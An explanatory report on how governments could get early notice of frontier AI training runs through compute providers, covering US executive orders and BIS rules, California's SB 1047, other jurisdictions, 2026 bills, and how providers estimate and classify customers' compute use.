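# Early government notice of frontier AI training through reports from compute providers

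## What is a frontier training run, and why would a government want early notice of it?

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts these numbers until the model performs well. This takes so much computing power, or compute, that only a handful of organisations can pay for it. Researchers measure compute by counting the additions and multiplications that chips perform, which are called floating-point operations (FLOP). A frontier training run is one large enough to produce a model that is among the most capable of its time. According to the research group Epoch AI, the largest known run as of July 2026 produced Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 500 trillion trillion.

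Outside China, most of the chips capable of frontier training are in data centres owned by a few companies. Those companies can know about a very large training job well before the public hears of the resulting model. Since 2023, several researchers and Microsoft have proposed that these companies share some of that knowledge with the government.

### From chips to a released model

A developer must buy or rent chips before it can start a frontier training run. Such orders are rarely arranged on the spot, because suitable chips are scarce, a run needs at least thousands of them, and a purchase worth tens of millions of dollars normally goes through a sales team (Egan and Heim, 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*). The supplier therefore usually knows of the order before training begins.

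Engineers then connect the chips into a cluster, a group networked closely enough to work on one job. The chips constantly exchange intermediate results, and distance makes that less efficient, so clusters have mostly stood in a single large data centre. According to Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), OpenAI developed GPT-4 on a machine that Microsoft had built for OpenAI's exclusive use west of Des Moines, Iowa, with more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips and a 400-gigabit-per-second connection for each server. Microsoft announced the machine in 2020, more than two years before GPT-4 came out in March 2023, but outsiders could not tell from the announcement when OpenAI would start the run or how large it would be.

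Training begins with pre-training, the long stage in which the model learns from a very large dataset, much of it text from the internet. Post-training then refines the model, for example through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for outputs that score well. In early 2024, post-training typically needed much less compute than pre-training, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). After post-training, the developer tests the model, may let its own staff start using it, and eventually releases it as a service or by publishing the weights.

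Training the most capable systems takes months, and only a few companies attempt it, once or twice a year, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). In its spending estimates, Epoch AI allows for several more months between a company's use of research and training compute and the model's public release. Developers also refine their methods over many trial runs, and Egan and Heim estimated that they could use two to four times the final run's compute in total.

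### Who supplies the compute

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "compute provider" for any firm that makes computing resources available for developing or running AI. This is usually a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which rents out chips by the hour. The definition also covers companies such as Meta that use their chips mainly for their own AI teams, because a large technology company could otherwise escape the rules by calling its use internal. It excludes services that offer access only to a finished model. A year earlier, Egan and Heim thought in-house compute might be worth including, but they wanted more research first and expected that the president would have to grant new authority to cover it.

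Developers rent computing power because a large data centre is expensive to build and cheaper to run at scale. Renting matters to a government because a second company then signs the contract, sends the bills and operates the machines, so it has its own record of the run. If the developer owns the cluster, no other company is in a position to report the run, and a provider report is much the same as a developer's statement about itself.

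Renting chips and owning them are both common among the leading developers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to parent companies that own very large numbers of chips. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, owns data centres and now rents some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google, so it is both a developer and a provider. Adding up Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 gives OpenAI and Anthropic just under half of the compute that these five developers used. That share covers all their computing, including serving users, so it gives only a rough idea of how many training runs take place on rented chips.

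Customers of this kind are hard for a supplier to overlook. Egan and Heim expected nearly all customers to fall either far below the scale of a frontier run or clearly above it, because AI systems' use of compute varies by orders of magnitude. OpenAI, for example, has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. But a large bill does not show that the customer is training a model. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the other half to serve users. Epoch AI also estimates that the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of that year, so many other organisations have large numbers of chips.

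### The size of clusters and runs in 2026

The three largest AI data centres in operation can each draw more power for computing than the city of San Diego uses on average (about 800 megawatts), though they may not always run at full capacity. The power figures below come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), and the owners and users come from a separate Epoch AI list.

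| Data centre | Owner | Users | Power capacity for computing, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | about 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | about 946 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | about 824 MW |

At each of the three, the owner supplies compute to at least one outside company. The figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements. Such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so the ranking could easily be wrong. The ranking also depends on the measure, because chips differ in how much computing they do per watt. Colossus 2 ranks first by computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

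Epoch AI measures a computing site's capacity by the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, that would match its peak speed. By this measure, the record for a single site rose from about 100,000 H100s in September 2024 to about 760,000 in late May 2026, doubling roughly every seven months. A site this large may not be used for a single training run, since its owner can divide it among customers or run many jobs at once.

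Much less is known about the runs themselves. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 4 took about 25 times the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that Belfield gives for GPT-4. But xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and a year later its training run was still the largest known. Either growth had slowed or developers had not disclosed larger runs, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

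### The case for early notice

Until late 2023, only developers knew the specifics of their frontier training runs. Sastry and colleagues wrote that the US government typically learned of an advanced model after its developer had announced it, and Belfield adds that companies sometimes chose to notify officials beforehand. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, was the first US attempt to change this.

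The idea of involving the data centres came from banking. Under "know your customer" (KYC) rules, banks must verify who a client is, assess the risk and watch for suspicious transactions. In May 2023 Microsoft proposed a similar duty for the operators of AI data centres, as part of a licensing system. Developers of highly capable models would need a licence, with "advance notification of large training runs" among its conditions. The data centres would need licences too, and Microsoft suggested that their operators could report to a regulator any substantial use of compute consistent with a large training run. Microsoft was not a neutral party, since it was both a leading compute provider and OpenAI's supplier, but its proposal would have placed a burden on its own business.

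Egan and Heim credited Microsoft and worked out the customer checks in much more detail. They argued that more training compute typically yields a more capable model, and that nobody can reliably predict which dangerous capabilities will appear as models grow. While a model is still being developed, the provider knows how much compute the customer has ordered or used. A government that learns who is using the most therefore learns where a sudden advance is likely to come from. Under their scheme, providers would report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile, rather than every large run. The suggested warning signs included a request for significantly more compute than the leading models of the day had needed, unclear funding, and strong ties to a country of concern.

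They also expected the scheme to build the government's competence. Officials would know which companies to talk to about risks, could check whether developers kept the voluntary safety commitments they had made to the White House, and would learn about the industry by dealing with it. This benefit may be more dependable than a warning, because officials would gain it even if no report was alarming.

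Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, say governments can use compute for three things: visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means understanding who develops and uses advanced AI, and how. Allocation means steering compute towards some projects and away from others, and enforcement means responding when someone breaks the rules. They place provider reports under visibility and argue that the other two depend on it. For example, a court cannot penalise a developer for skipping a mandatory safety measure if the authorities never learn of the training run. Knowing where the chips are and who owns them is not enough, because the owners rent them out. Reports of large-scale use would show governments who is using them.

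The same paper explains why a government would want notice during training rather than at release. Training ties up thousands of chips for months, but once a model exists, a single copy runs on relatively little compute. Thieves can steal the weights or the developer can publish them, after which nobody can track every copy. Some risks may also arise while a company is using the model internally, before release.

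The case for early notice relies on compute as a proxy for capability, and its proponents concede that the proxy is imperfect. Microsoft doubted that a compute threshold would last, since better algorithms achieve the same result with fewer operations. Specialised models can also be powerful with little compute. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) notes that AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures better than any human, took fewer than 10²³ operations. The paper argues that much depends on whether the danger lies in relative or absolute capability. If the danger comes from whichever model is most capable, reports on the largest runs will keep identifying the right companies for as long as larger runs yield better models. If it comes from a fixed ability, such as competent help with a biological weapon, smaller and cheaper runs will eventually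 reach it without anyone having to report them. Provider reports are therefore well suited to the first problem but help only temporarily with the second.

### Knowing, checking and permitting

Proposals in this field often bundle early notice with much stronger measures. Microsoft proposed making notice a condition of a licence. Belfield describes how advance notification could develop into mandatory risk assessment, and perhaps eventually into a requirement that regulators approve a run before it starts. Critics of licensing object that it could shut out competitors and let the largest companies capture their regulator. These objections apply much less to a duty to report alone, because it gives an agency no power to refuse anything. Developers may still resist reporting, however, if they expect it to lead to licensing.

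Heim and colleagues distinguish four things a provider can do. It keeps records when it collects and stores high-level information about a customer's use, verifies when it actively checks the customer's identity or activities, and enforces when it restricts access to the chips. It reports when it passes information to the authorities. In many cases, Heim and colleagues would have the provider keep its records to itself until an existing legal power, such as a warrant, required it to hand them over. They give a large training run as an example of a case where regulators might instead require a report without having to ask for it each time. Early notice depends on such reports, because an agency that does not know of a run has no reason to ask for the records.

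What remains, with the stronger measures set aside, is knowledge of who is training, how much compute they are using and when. Four tests help in judging any source of it:

- Lead time is the interval between the government's learning of a run and some later event. Release is the obvious event to count to, but the model's first internal use comes sooner and may already carry risk.
- Detail is how much the information contains beyond the bare fact that a large job exists: the customer and its owners, the amount of compute, the dates, the kind of work.
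- Coverage is the share of frontier training runs that the source would reveal, including those on chips that the developer owns.
- Usefulness for action is whether officials could do something with the information that they could not have done without it, such as arranging to test a model before its release.

The earlier a compute provider has to report a training run, the less information it can give. When a customer signs for a cluster, the provider can report little, because the run's total compute becomes clear only as the customer uses the cluster. The provider can report that total precisely at the end of training, but by then the developer's staff may already be working with the model.

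## What have governments required compute providers to report?

No government appears to have put into force a rule requiring compute providers to report their customers' large training runs. The United States came closest. In 2023 and 2024 it called for reports on foreign customers' runs, on developers' own runs and on large clusters, and it drafted two detailed rules. President Trump revoked the order behind these reports in January 2025. By then the government had carried out one mandatory survey but had not finalized either rule.

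### Executive Orders 13984 and 14110

US efforts to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers began as a measure against hackers. Foreign attackers rented American servers, used them to spy or steal data, and moved to other servers before investigators could obtain any records. Some rented through resellers abroad that did not check who their customers were. On 19 January 2021, the day before leaving office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The department asked for comments that September but had not proposed a rule by October 2023, when President Biden signed an order on AI that built on Trump's.

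Section 4.2 of the White House's *EO 14110* (2023) contained three reporting duties:

- **Developers.** Companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" had to report on their training plans, on who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and on the results of safety tests. The term means, roughly, a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public health.
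- **Cluster owners.** Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, its location and its total computing power.
- **Cloud companies.** US cloud companies would have to report when a foreign person used their service to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The report had to give at least the customer's identity and the existence of the run. Foreign resellers would send the same information to the US company, which would pass it on.

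Commerce had 90 days to impose the duties on developers and cluster owners, but for cloud companies it only had to propose regulations within that time. The government could therefore start collecting information from developers and cluster owners at once, but it could not require cloud companies to report on foreign customers until it issued a final rule.

The order also set reporting thresholds, which applied until Commerce chose its own. They covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. They also covered clusters that were in a single data centre, had connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that speed takes roughly 100,000 H100 chips at 16-bit precision, about the size of the largest known AI site in September 2024.

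For foreign customers, the order's interim definition covered a model only if its training required more than 10²⁶ operations and the customer trained it on a cluster above the size threshold. A run spread over several smaller sites would have fallen outside this definition, however many operations it used in total.

### The January 2024 rule on cloud customers

On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls, published its proposal as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The National Law Review points out that the proposal carried out one order from Trump and one from Biden, and that it looked like two rules joined together.

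The part that came from Trump's order would have required every US provider of rented processing, storage or networks to have a programme for identifying customers. It covered free trials and services that have little to do with AI, such as content delivery networks. Providers would have collected each customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, phone number and IP addresses. They would also have had to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer or had substantial control over it, and to keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used. Providers would have needed these details from every customer to tell who was foreign, but they would not have had to verify the identity of Americans.

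The part on AI training was much narrower. A provider would have had to report a "covered transaction" within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of learning that it had occurred. The term covered any dealing with a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a model above the technical threshold. BIS gave the example of a foreign company that signs an agreement to train such a model on a US provider's machines, so the 15 days could begin before training did. In another example, a US company invests in a foreign startup and pays partly in computing credits. The investor would have had to report the transaction if it had reason to believe that the startup would use the credits to train such a model.

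The provider would have had to report the customer's identity, owners and means of payment, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and completion dates, and the type of chip. It would also have had to describe how the customer protected its model weights and list any serious security breaches of the past four years. The provider could have taken the chip type from its own records, but it would probably have had to ask the customer about past breaches.

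BIS tried to stop providers from ignoring evidence to avoid reporting. Its definition of "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, which officials could infer from a company's wilful avoidance of the facts. But BIS agreed to exclude the foreign subsidiaries of US providers after commenters argued that the 2021 order did not reach them. A foreign developer that rented compute from such a subsidiary might never have appeared in a report.

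Most of the public comments that BIS discussed, 21 in all, dated from 2021, before anyone had suggested adding AI training. Many commenters supported record-keeping, but most expected the costs to be substantial, and some thought that capable attackers would get around identity checks. Others warned that foreign customers might move to cloud companies based elsewhere if the government could cut off their accounts. The proposal did allow the Commerce Secretary to prohibit accounts for particular foreigners, or for people in particular countries, after finding a pattern of malicious use. Because the commenters were considering checks on millions of ordinary accounts, their comments offer little evidence about reporting a few enormous training runs.

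BIS's cost estimate shows the same difference. It put the yearly cost of the whole rule at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is wide because BIS did not know how many companies resell cloud services. BIS based the low figure on 25 affected companies and the high figure on 1,837, which includes every telecommunications reseller in the census data, though BIS thought most of them would not be affected. About 84% of the high figure comes from checking new customers and keeping the identification programmes up to date. Handling all the reports, both those from foreign resellers and those on AI training, makes up $25,525 to $15.2 million of the total.

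BIS expected one report on a training run to take a provider 20 minutes on average. That looks optimistic for a form that covers four years of security breaches, but even several days of work would be a minor expense for a company renting out a cluster of this size. The identity checks were the expensive part, and a rule limited to very large training runs could omit most of them.

### The September 2024 rule on developers and clusters

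In September 2024 BIS proposed a second rule, to make reporting by developers and cluster owners permanent. The text in the Federal Register (2024) did not require cloud companies to report on their customers, although the title of the announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), suggests that it would.

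The rule applied to "covered U.S. persons", meaning US citizens and permanent residents, organisations set up under US law, including their foreign branches, and any individual located in the United States. Such a person had to notify BIS of either of two activities:

- conducting a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second and connections faster than 300 gigabits per second.

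Companies also had to report plans they meant to carry out within six months. They had to email notices every quarter. BIS would then send questions, which the company had to answer within 30 days. A company that had filed a notice and had nothing further to report had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

BIS tripled the connection speed in the cluster threshold and dropped the condition that all the machines be in a single data centre. It kept 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for training runs, and wrote that this exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Post-training also counted as training, because the definition covered any process by which a model learns from data and named reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. BIS planned to cover biological models in a separate survey.

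At the time, BIS believed that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It estimated that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on reporting. With 15 respondents, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight working weeks. This is far more than 20 minutes, mainly because BIS intended to ask developers about their safety tests, security and models. A cloud company with a large cluster but no model of its own would presumably have had much less to report.

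### Why no provider would have reported an American customer

Taken together, the two rules would have assigned the reports as follows, provided that the run and the cluster were above the thresholds.

| Who trains, and where | Who reports the run | Who reports the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| US developer on its own cluster | The developer | The developer |
| US developer on a US provider's cluster | The developer | The provider |
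| Foreign developer on a US provider's cluster | The provider | The provider |
| Foreign developer on a foreign company's cluster abroad | Nobody | Nobody |

A provider would have had to report a customer's training run only if the customer was foreign. Oracle, for example, would have had to report that it owned a large cluster in Abilene, and OpenAI would have had to report any large run it conducted there. But Oracle would not have had to report that OpenAI was using the cluster, how much compute it had used or when it had started. Nor would Amazon have had to report these details about Anthropic's use of its data centres. The government would therefore have learned about the leading American developers' runs from the developers themselves, and compute providers would have added only a list of clusters.

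This arrangement avoided asking two companies about the same run. However, if an American developer had failed to report a run or had understated its size, officials would have had no provider report to check against. They could have noticed a very large cluster for which nobody had reported any training, but this would have been weak evidence because large clusters also do other work. BIS could perhaps have asked the cluster's owner, since the rule allowed follow-up questions beyond the listed topics, but it was not required to.

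### The two laws behind the rules

The split between foreign and domestic customers follows partly from the laws that the government relied on.

The reports on foreign customers rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US economic sanctions. It allows the president to regulate dealings in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Biden's message to Congress, printed as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, presented the cloud reports as a response to a continuing emergency over malicious cyber activity. An American company training a model in Texas falls outside that emergency, and so, strictly speaking, does a foreign model that is dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon. In practice, the limit to cyber threats would have mattered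 less, because the order's interim test was based only on the amount of compute and the size of the cluster.

The legal basis for the reports from developers and cluster owners was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government ensure industry can supply the military. It lets the president demand information from "any person", including for studies of the industrial base. BIS argued in the Federal Register that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and cybersecurity software were already building AI into their products. It said the government therefore needed to know which companies were developing the most advanced models, whether the models were reliable and secure, and how adversaries might use them.

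Critics questioned whether this was really about defence production. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, describes the order as driven by broader worries about "societal harms" such as discrimination and job losses, and contrasts this with the Cold War law the order relied on. The criticism has some force against the order as a whole but less against the reporting duties, because a count of very large clusters and training runs is close to what an industrial survey normally collects. Trump revoked the order before a court had ruled on the question. The power behind the reporting duties only covers collecting information, so BIS could not have used it to stop a training run.

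The penalties also differed. Under the emergency-powers law, the civil penalty for failing to report could reach $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, so a contract worth billions of dollars could bring a penalty of billions. Wilful violations could lead to a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison. Wilfully ignoring a request under the Defense Production Act carries a fine of at most $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

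The phrase "any person" in the Defense Production Act isn't limited to foreigners or to a company's own activities, so on its face the Act would have let BIS ask cloud companies about their American customers' training runs. However, companies generally may not disclose customers' content or records to the government, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026). That prohibition is in the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which has exceptions for cases such as warrants, emergencies and the customer's consent. Lawyers could argue about whether a demand under the Defense Production Act would override it. A new statute could settle the matter by requiring the reports, and a provider could also write consent into its contracts.

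### California's SB 1047

One American bill, California's SB 1047, did cover domestic customers. The state legislature passed it in August 2024. The bill mainly set safety duties for developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train, but one section applied to anyone operating a computing cluster that met the threshold in Biden's order, 10²⁰ operations per second.

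Whenever a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, the operator would have had to:

- record the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer reached the cluster, with dates and times
- retain records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
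- be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was training or running there.

The section would have applied regardless of the customer's nationality, so it would have covered OpenAI, Anthropic and everyone else who rented at that scale. But it required operators to keep records, not to report them. The records would have been useful for investigating an accident after it happened or for checking a developer's claims. They would not have given early notice unless the attorney general had regularly asked every large operator for them.

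Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly to regulating models based on their size and cost, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security. He did not focus on the clusters in his veto message. SB 53, the frontier AI law he signed a year later, left out the cluster section.

### What the government collected before the revocation

BIS sent its mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. According to the Federal Register, the survey went to companies that BIS had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. BIS wrote that it had collected the information the order required from developers and cluster owners, and its press release later called this a "pilot survey".

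The public knows little else about the survey. The Defense Production Act forbids the government to publish the answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defence. BIS did not announce who had replied, how many clusters they had listed or whether the answers had changed any decision. It is also unclear whether BIS surveyed companies for providing cloud computing or only for developing models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google do both, but a company that only rented out a large cluster may not have received the survey. The survey does show that BIS could identify and question the relevant companies within three months, but nobody outside the government can judge whether the answers were accurate or useful.

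AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a public database of AI laws and policies, still listed the September rule as a proposal in mid-November 2024. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction to collect quarterly notices and the specific authority for reports on foreign customers' training runs.

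Much of the legal authority remained, however. Trump did not revoke his own 2021 order, so Commerce could still finish the rule on identifying foreign cloud customers. BIS also kept its general power to survey industry under a 2012 order, so it could in principle send AI developers and cluster owners another survey without a new law. BIS would probably need a new presidential order to demand reports on foreign customers' training runs, but that would not require Congress to act either.

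### Provider duties in Europe and China

The European Union, the United Kingdom and China do not appear to require compute providers to report customers' training runs. The EU's AI Act uses "provider" to mean the company that develops a model. That company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of finding that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ operations. The owner of the chips has no such duty. A separate 2024 EU regulation requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report each year on matters such as energy and water use. Officials can learn from these reports that a large site exists, but not who is training models there.

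British law requires cloud companies to report serious cyber incidents, and a government bill introduced in November 2025 would extend this duty to large data centres. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require security assessments and registration from companies whose public services could influence opinion. The Chinese duties apply when a company offers a service, which may be long after it trained the model. Chinese officials may have less need for a formal reporting rule because some of the country's large cloud providers are state-owned telecommunications companies.

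### American bills in 2026

Congress returned to cloud computing in 2026, mostly out of concern about China. US export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies but, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, do not clearly cover renting the same chips remotely. On 12 January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explained that the bill still needed Senate approval and the president's signature. If BIS then required licences, it would learn from the applications who wanted the compute, but only for customers that export controls restrict.

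At about the same time, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, drafted a bill that was closer to Trump's order of 2021. The U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026) would have given Commerce 180 days to write regulations requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. Companies would have had to tell the intelligence agencies and the government's cybersecurity agency about any customer associated with a "specified foreign entity", a tax-law term that mainly covers companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The draft's full title mentions the training of AI models, but the duty would have applied whatever the customer used the service for, so officials might have had to pick out training runs from a long list of ordinary accounts. Gottheimer thought such a bill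 was necessary, which also suggests that BIS had still not finished the customer checks it proposed in 2024.

In June 2026, Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, proposed making reporting voluntary instead of mandatory. They announced the Cloud Security Act on 26 June. The official record, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), shows that the bill was introduced on 30 June and went to the Judiciary Committee. It would amend the Stored Communications Act so that cloud companies could voluntarily tell Commerce about suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries. Gottheimer's office called the reports voluntary, but the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) quotes Moolenaar as promising that the bill would "require" companies to verify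 their users' identity. The official title, which includes the phrase "exceptions for notifications", fits Gottheimer's description better.

The Cloud Security Act would remove a legal obstacle, since a cloud company that warns the government about a suspicious customer currently risks breaking the law. But it would do little for early notice of frontier training in general, because it would not cover American developers or foreign ones with no link to an adversary. A cloud company would also have to become suspicious on its own, based on what it could tell from its own records, and then choose to report a paying customer.

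## What can a compute provider see of a customer's training run?

A compute provider can see who is renting a very large cluster, which chips it contains and how long the customer has had them. From this the provider can calculate the most computation the customer could have done. It can often also tell whether the chips are training a model, although reinforcement learning makes this harder. It cannot normally see the training data or find out what the model can do.

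### Five layers of data

Heim and colleagues sort information about a customer into five layers, from the customer's name to the code the customer runs. They relied on providers' privacy policies and on interviews with six large and small providers between October 2023 and February 2024, so practices may have changed since.

| Layer | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer distort it? |
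|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, payment card, IP addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster data | Power draw, network traffic between machines | Yes | To some extent, probably by making the job slower |
| Chip data | How busy the chips are, memory traffic | Some do | To some extent, probably by making the job slower |
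| Code and data | Programs, training data, settings | No | Does not apply |

Sign-up details prove little on their own, because a customer can give a false name or connect through another country. But so few customers rent at frontier scale that a provider can investigate each one thoroughly. Heim and colleagues suggest the "enhanced due diligence" that banks carry out on riskier clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on whoever ultimately owns the company. These checks matter most for unfamiliar customers, since Amazon, for example, already knows who Anthropic is.

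Billing records are the most dependable source of information because the provider creates them itself. To bill a customer, it has to know how many chips it assigned to that customer and for how long. However, a reserved chip costs the same whether it is idle or busy, so the bill shows how much capacity the customer had but not how the customer used it.

Providers measure power and network traffic to keep their machines working properly. The traffic also shows which machines are working together, since machines that constantly exchange large amounts of data are probably on the same job. This helps providers distinguish a customer running one job on 50,000 chips from a customer running fifty smaller jobs.

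Chip data is the most direct evidence of how much computing takes place. Counters inside each chip record how busy its processing cores are and how quickly data moves in and out of memory. Only some providers collect these readings. A provider that rents out bare machines and leaves the operating system to the customer may need the customer's help to get them.

Providers' terms generally let them look at a customer's code and training data only to keep the cluster running or when the law compels them. Heim and colleagues consider routine inspection unacceptable.

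### Compute accounting

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a customer has used, or could have used. The basic formula is:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the number of operations per second a chip can theoretically perform, and utilisation is the share of that speed the job achieves. The provider can take the number of chips and the time from its billing records, and the peak speed from the manufacturer's specifications. It usually has to assume a value for utilisation.

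Heim and colleagues give an example based on the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order. They write that a customer would need around 60,000 H100 chips for 90 days, at a utilisation of 34%. The H100's peak speed is about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in training, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds. The formula then gives:

60,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.34 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶

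This is well above the threshold, which fewer than 40,000 chips would have reached. The paper's figure would fit a chip with a peak speed of only about 6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A rule that relies on such estimates therefore has to specify which peak speed to use, especially because an H100 is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit.

The formula is most reliable for showing that a run stayed below a threshold. If a customer rents 5,000 H100s for 90 days, the chips can perform at most about 4 × 10²⁵ operations in 16-bit arithmetic, or 8 × 10²⁵ in 8-bit. The provider can tell from the bill alone that no run on that cluster reached 10²⁶ operations, although the customer may also be using chips elsewhere.

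For a larger customer, the same calculation shows only that a frontier run was possible. The customer may have used all its chips for one run, or it may have trained many small models, served users or left some chips idle. Rented capacity is therefore an upper limit on the size of any single run.

The true figure can be far below that limit. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains enough detail to check this for one model. The company pre-trained Beam on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips over 21.9 days. At the peak speed given in the report, 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, the chips could have performed about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in that time.

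The number of operations needed for pre-training can be estimated separately from the model and its data. A common rule of thumb is to multiply six by the number of parameters (weights) the model uses for each token (piece of text), and then by the number of tokens in the data. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters per token and learned from 23.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The upper limit calculated from rented capacity is almost eight times as high.

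Most of the gap comes from low utilisation, which averaged 18% while the job was running. Reflection AI also lost time to hardware and software faults, which interrupted the job 103 times, and the cluster ran other work for 1.7 days. Overall, the company spent 77% of the 21.9 days on training steps that counted towards the final model.

A provider that assumed 34% utilisation, as in the H100 example, would have estimated 8.9 × 10²⁴ operations, 2.7 times too high. An error of this size matters for a run close to a reporting threshold, but much less for identifying which customers are training at the frontier, because customers' compute use varies by orders of magnitude.

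Providers can better estimate how many operations a training run performs by measuring utilisation, but they need the right measurement. Nvidia's standard utilisation reading gives the share of time in which a chip is doing anything, so it can be close to 100% while the chip performs only a fifth of the operations it could. Power draw is also only a rough guide. A busy chip uses much more electricity than an idle one, but its consumption does not rise in proportion to the number of operations.

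Counting operations on the chip itself would be more precise. The H100 already has performance counters that can help, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, not for proving anything to a regulator. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates billing records as usable now but on-chip meters for governance as still needing research and development. It cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that getting them into enough data centres would take another four years. Even an exact count would include failed experiments and other work, so the provider would still have to work out which operations belonged to which run.

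### Telling training from other work

Workload classification means inferring what kind of job is running. It is possible because training puts different demands on the chips than serving users does. When a model answers a question, the chips perform only a "forward pass" to calculate the model's output. In training, they also perform a "backward pass" to calculate how to change each weight, and then update the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computing as just processing it.

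Heim and colleagues expected frontier training in 2024 to have recognisable features. It would occupy tens of thousands of chips and keep them busy at a fairly constant rate. The chips would exchange data in regular patterns that depend on how the developer had divided the work. Little data would pass between the cluster and the internet, whereas a model serving users constantly receives questions and sends back answers.

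The best-known early evidence comes from a supercomputer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) used a public dataset of about 3,430 AI jobs, with measurements such as processor use, memory use and temperature. Classifiers trained on these measurements reached 95% accuracy in identifying which of ten model architectures a job used. This is mainly evidence that technical data can be used to distinguish kinds of AI model, and it does not directly show that a provider could tell training from serving users.

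Heim and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the result would hold in commercial data centres. The researchers ran most of the labelled jobs themselves, so the software and data were probably more uniform than those of real customers. The work also covered few types and sizes of machine. An error rate of 5% may also be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

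Because frontier training runs are rare, even an accurate test for them could produce mostly false flags. Suppose providers are hosting 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are frontier training runs, and a test classifies 95% of each group correctly. It would flag 19 of the 20 frontier runs but also 49 of the other 980 jobs, so more than 70% of the flags would be wrong.

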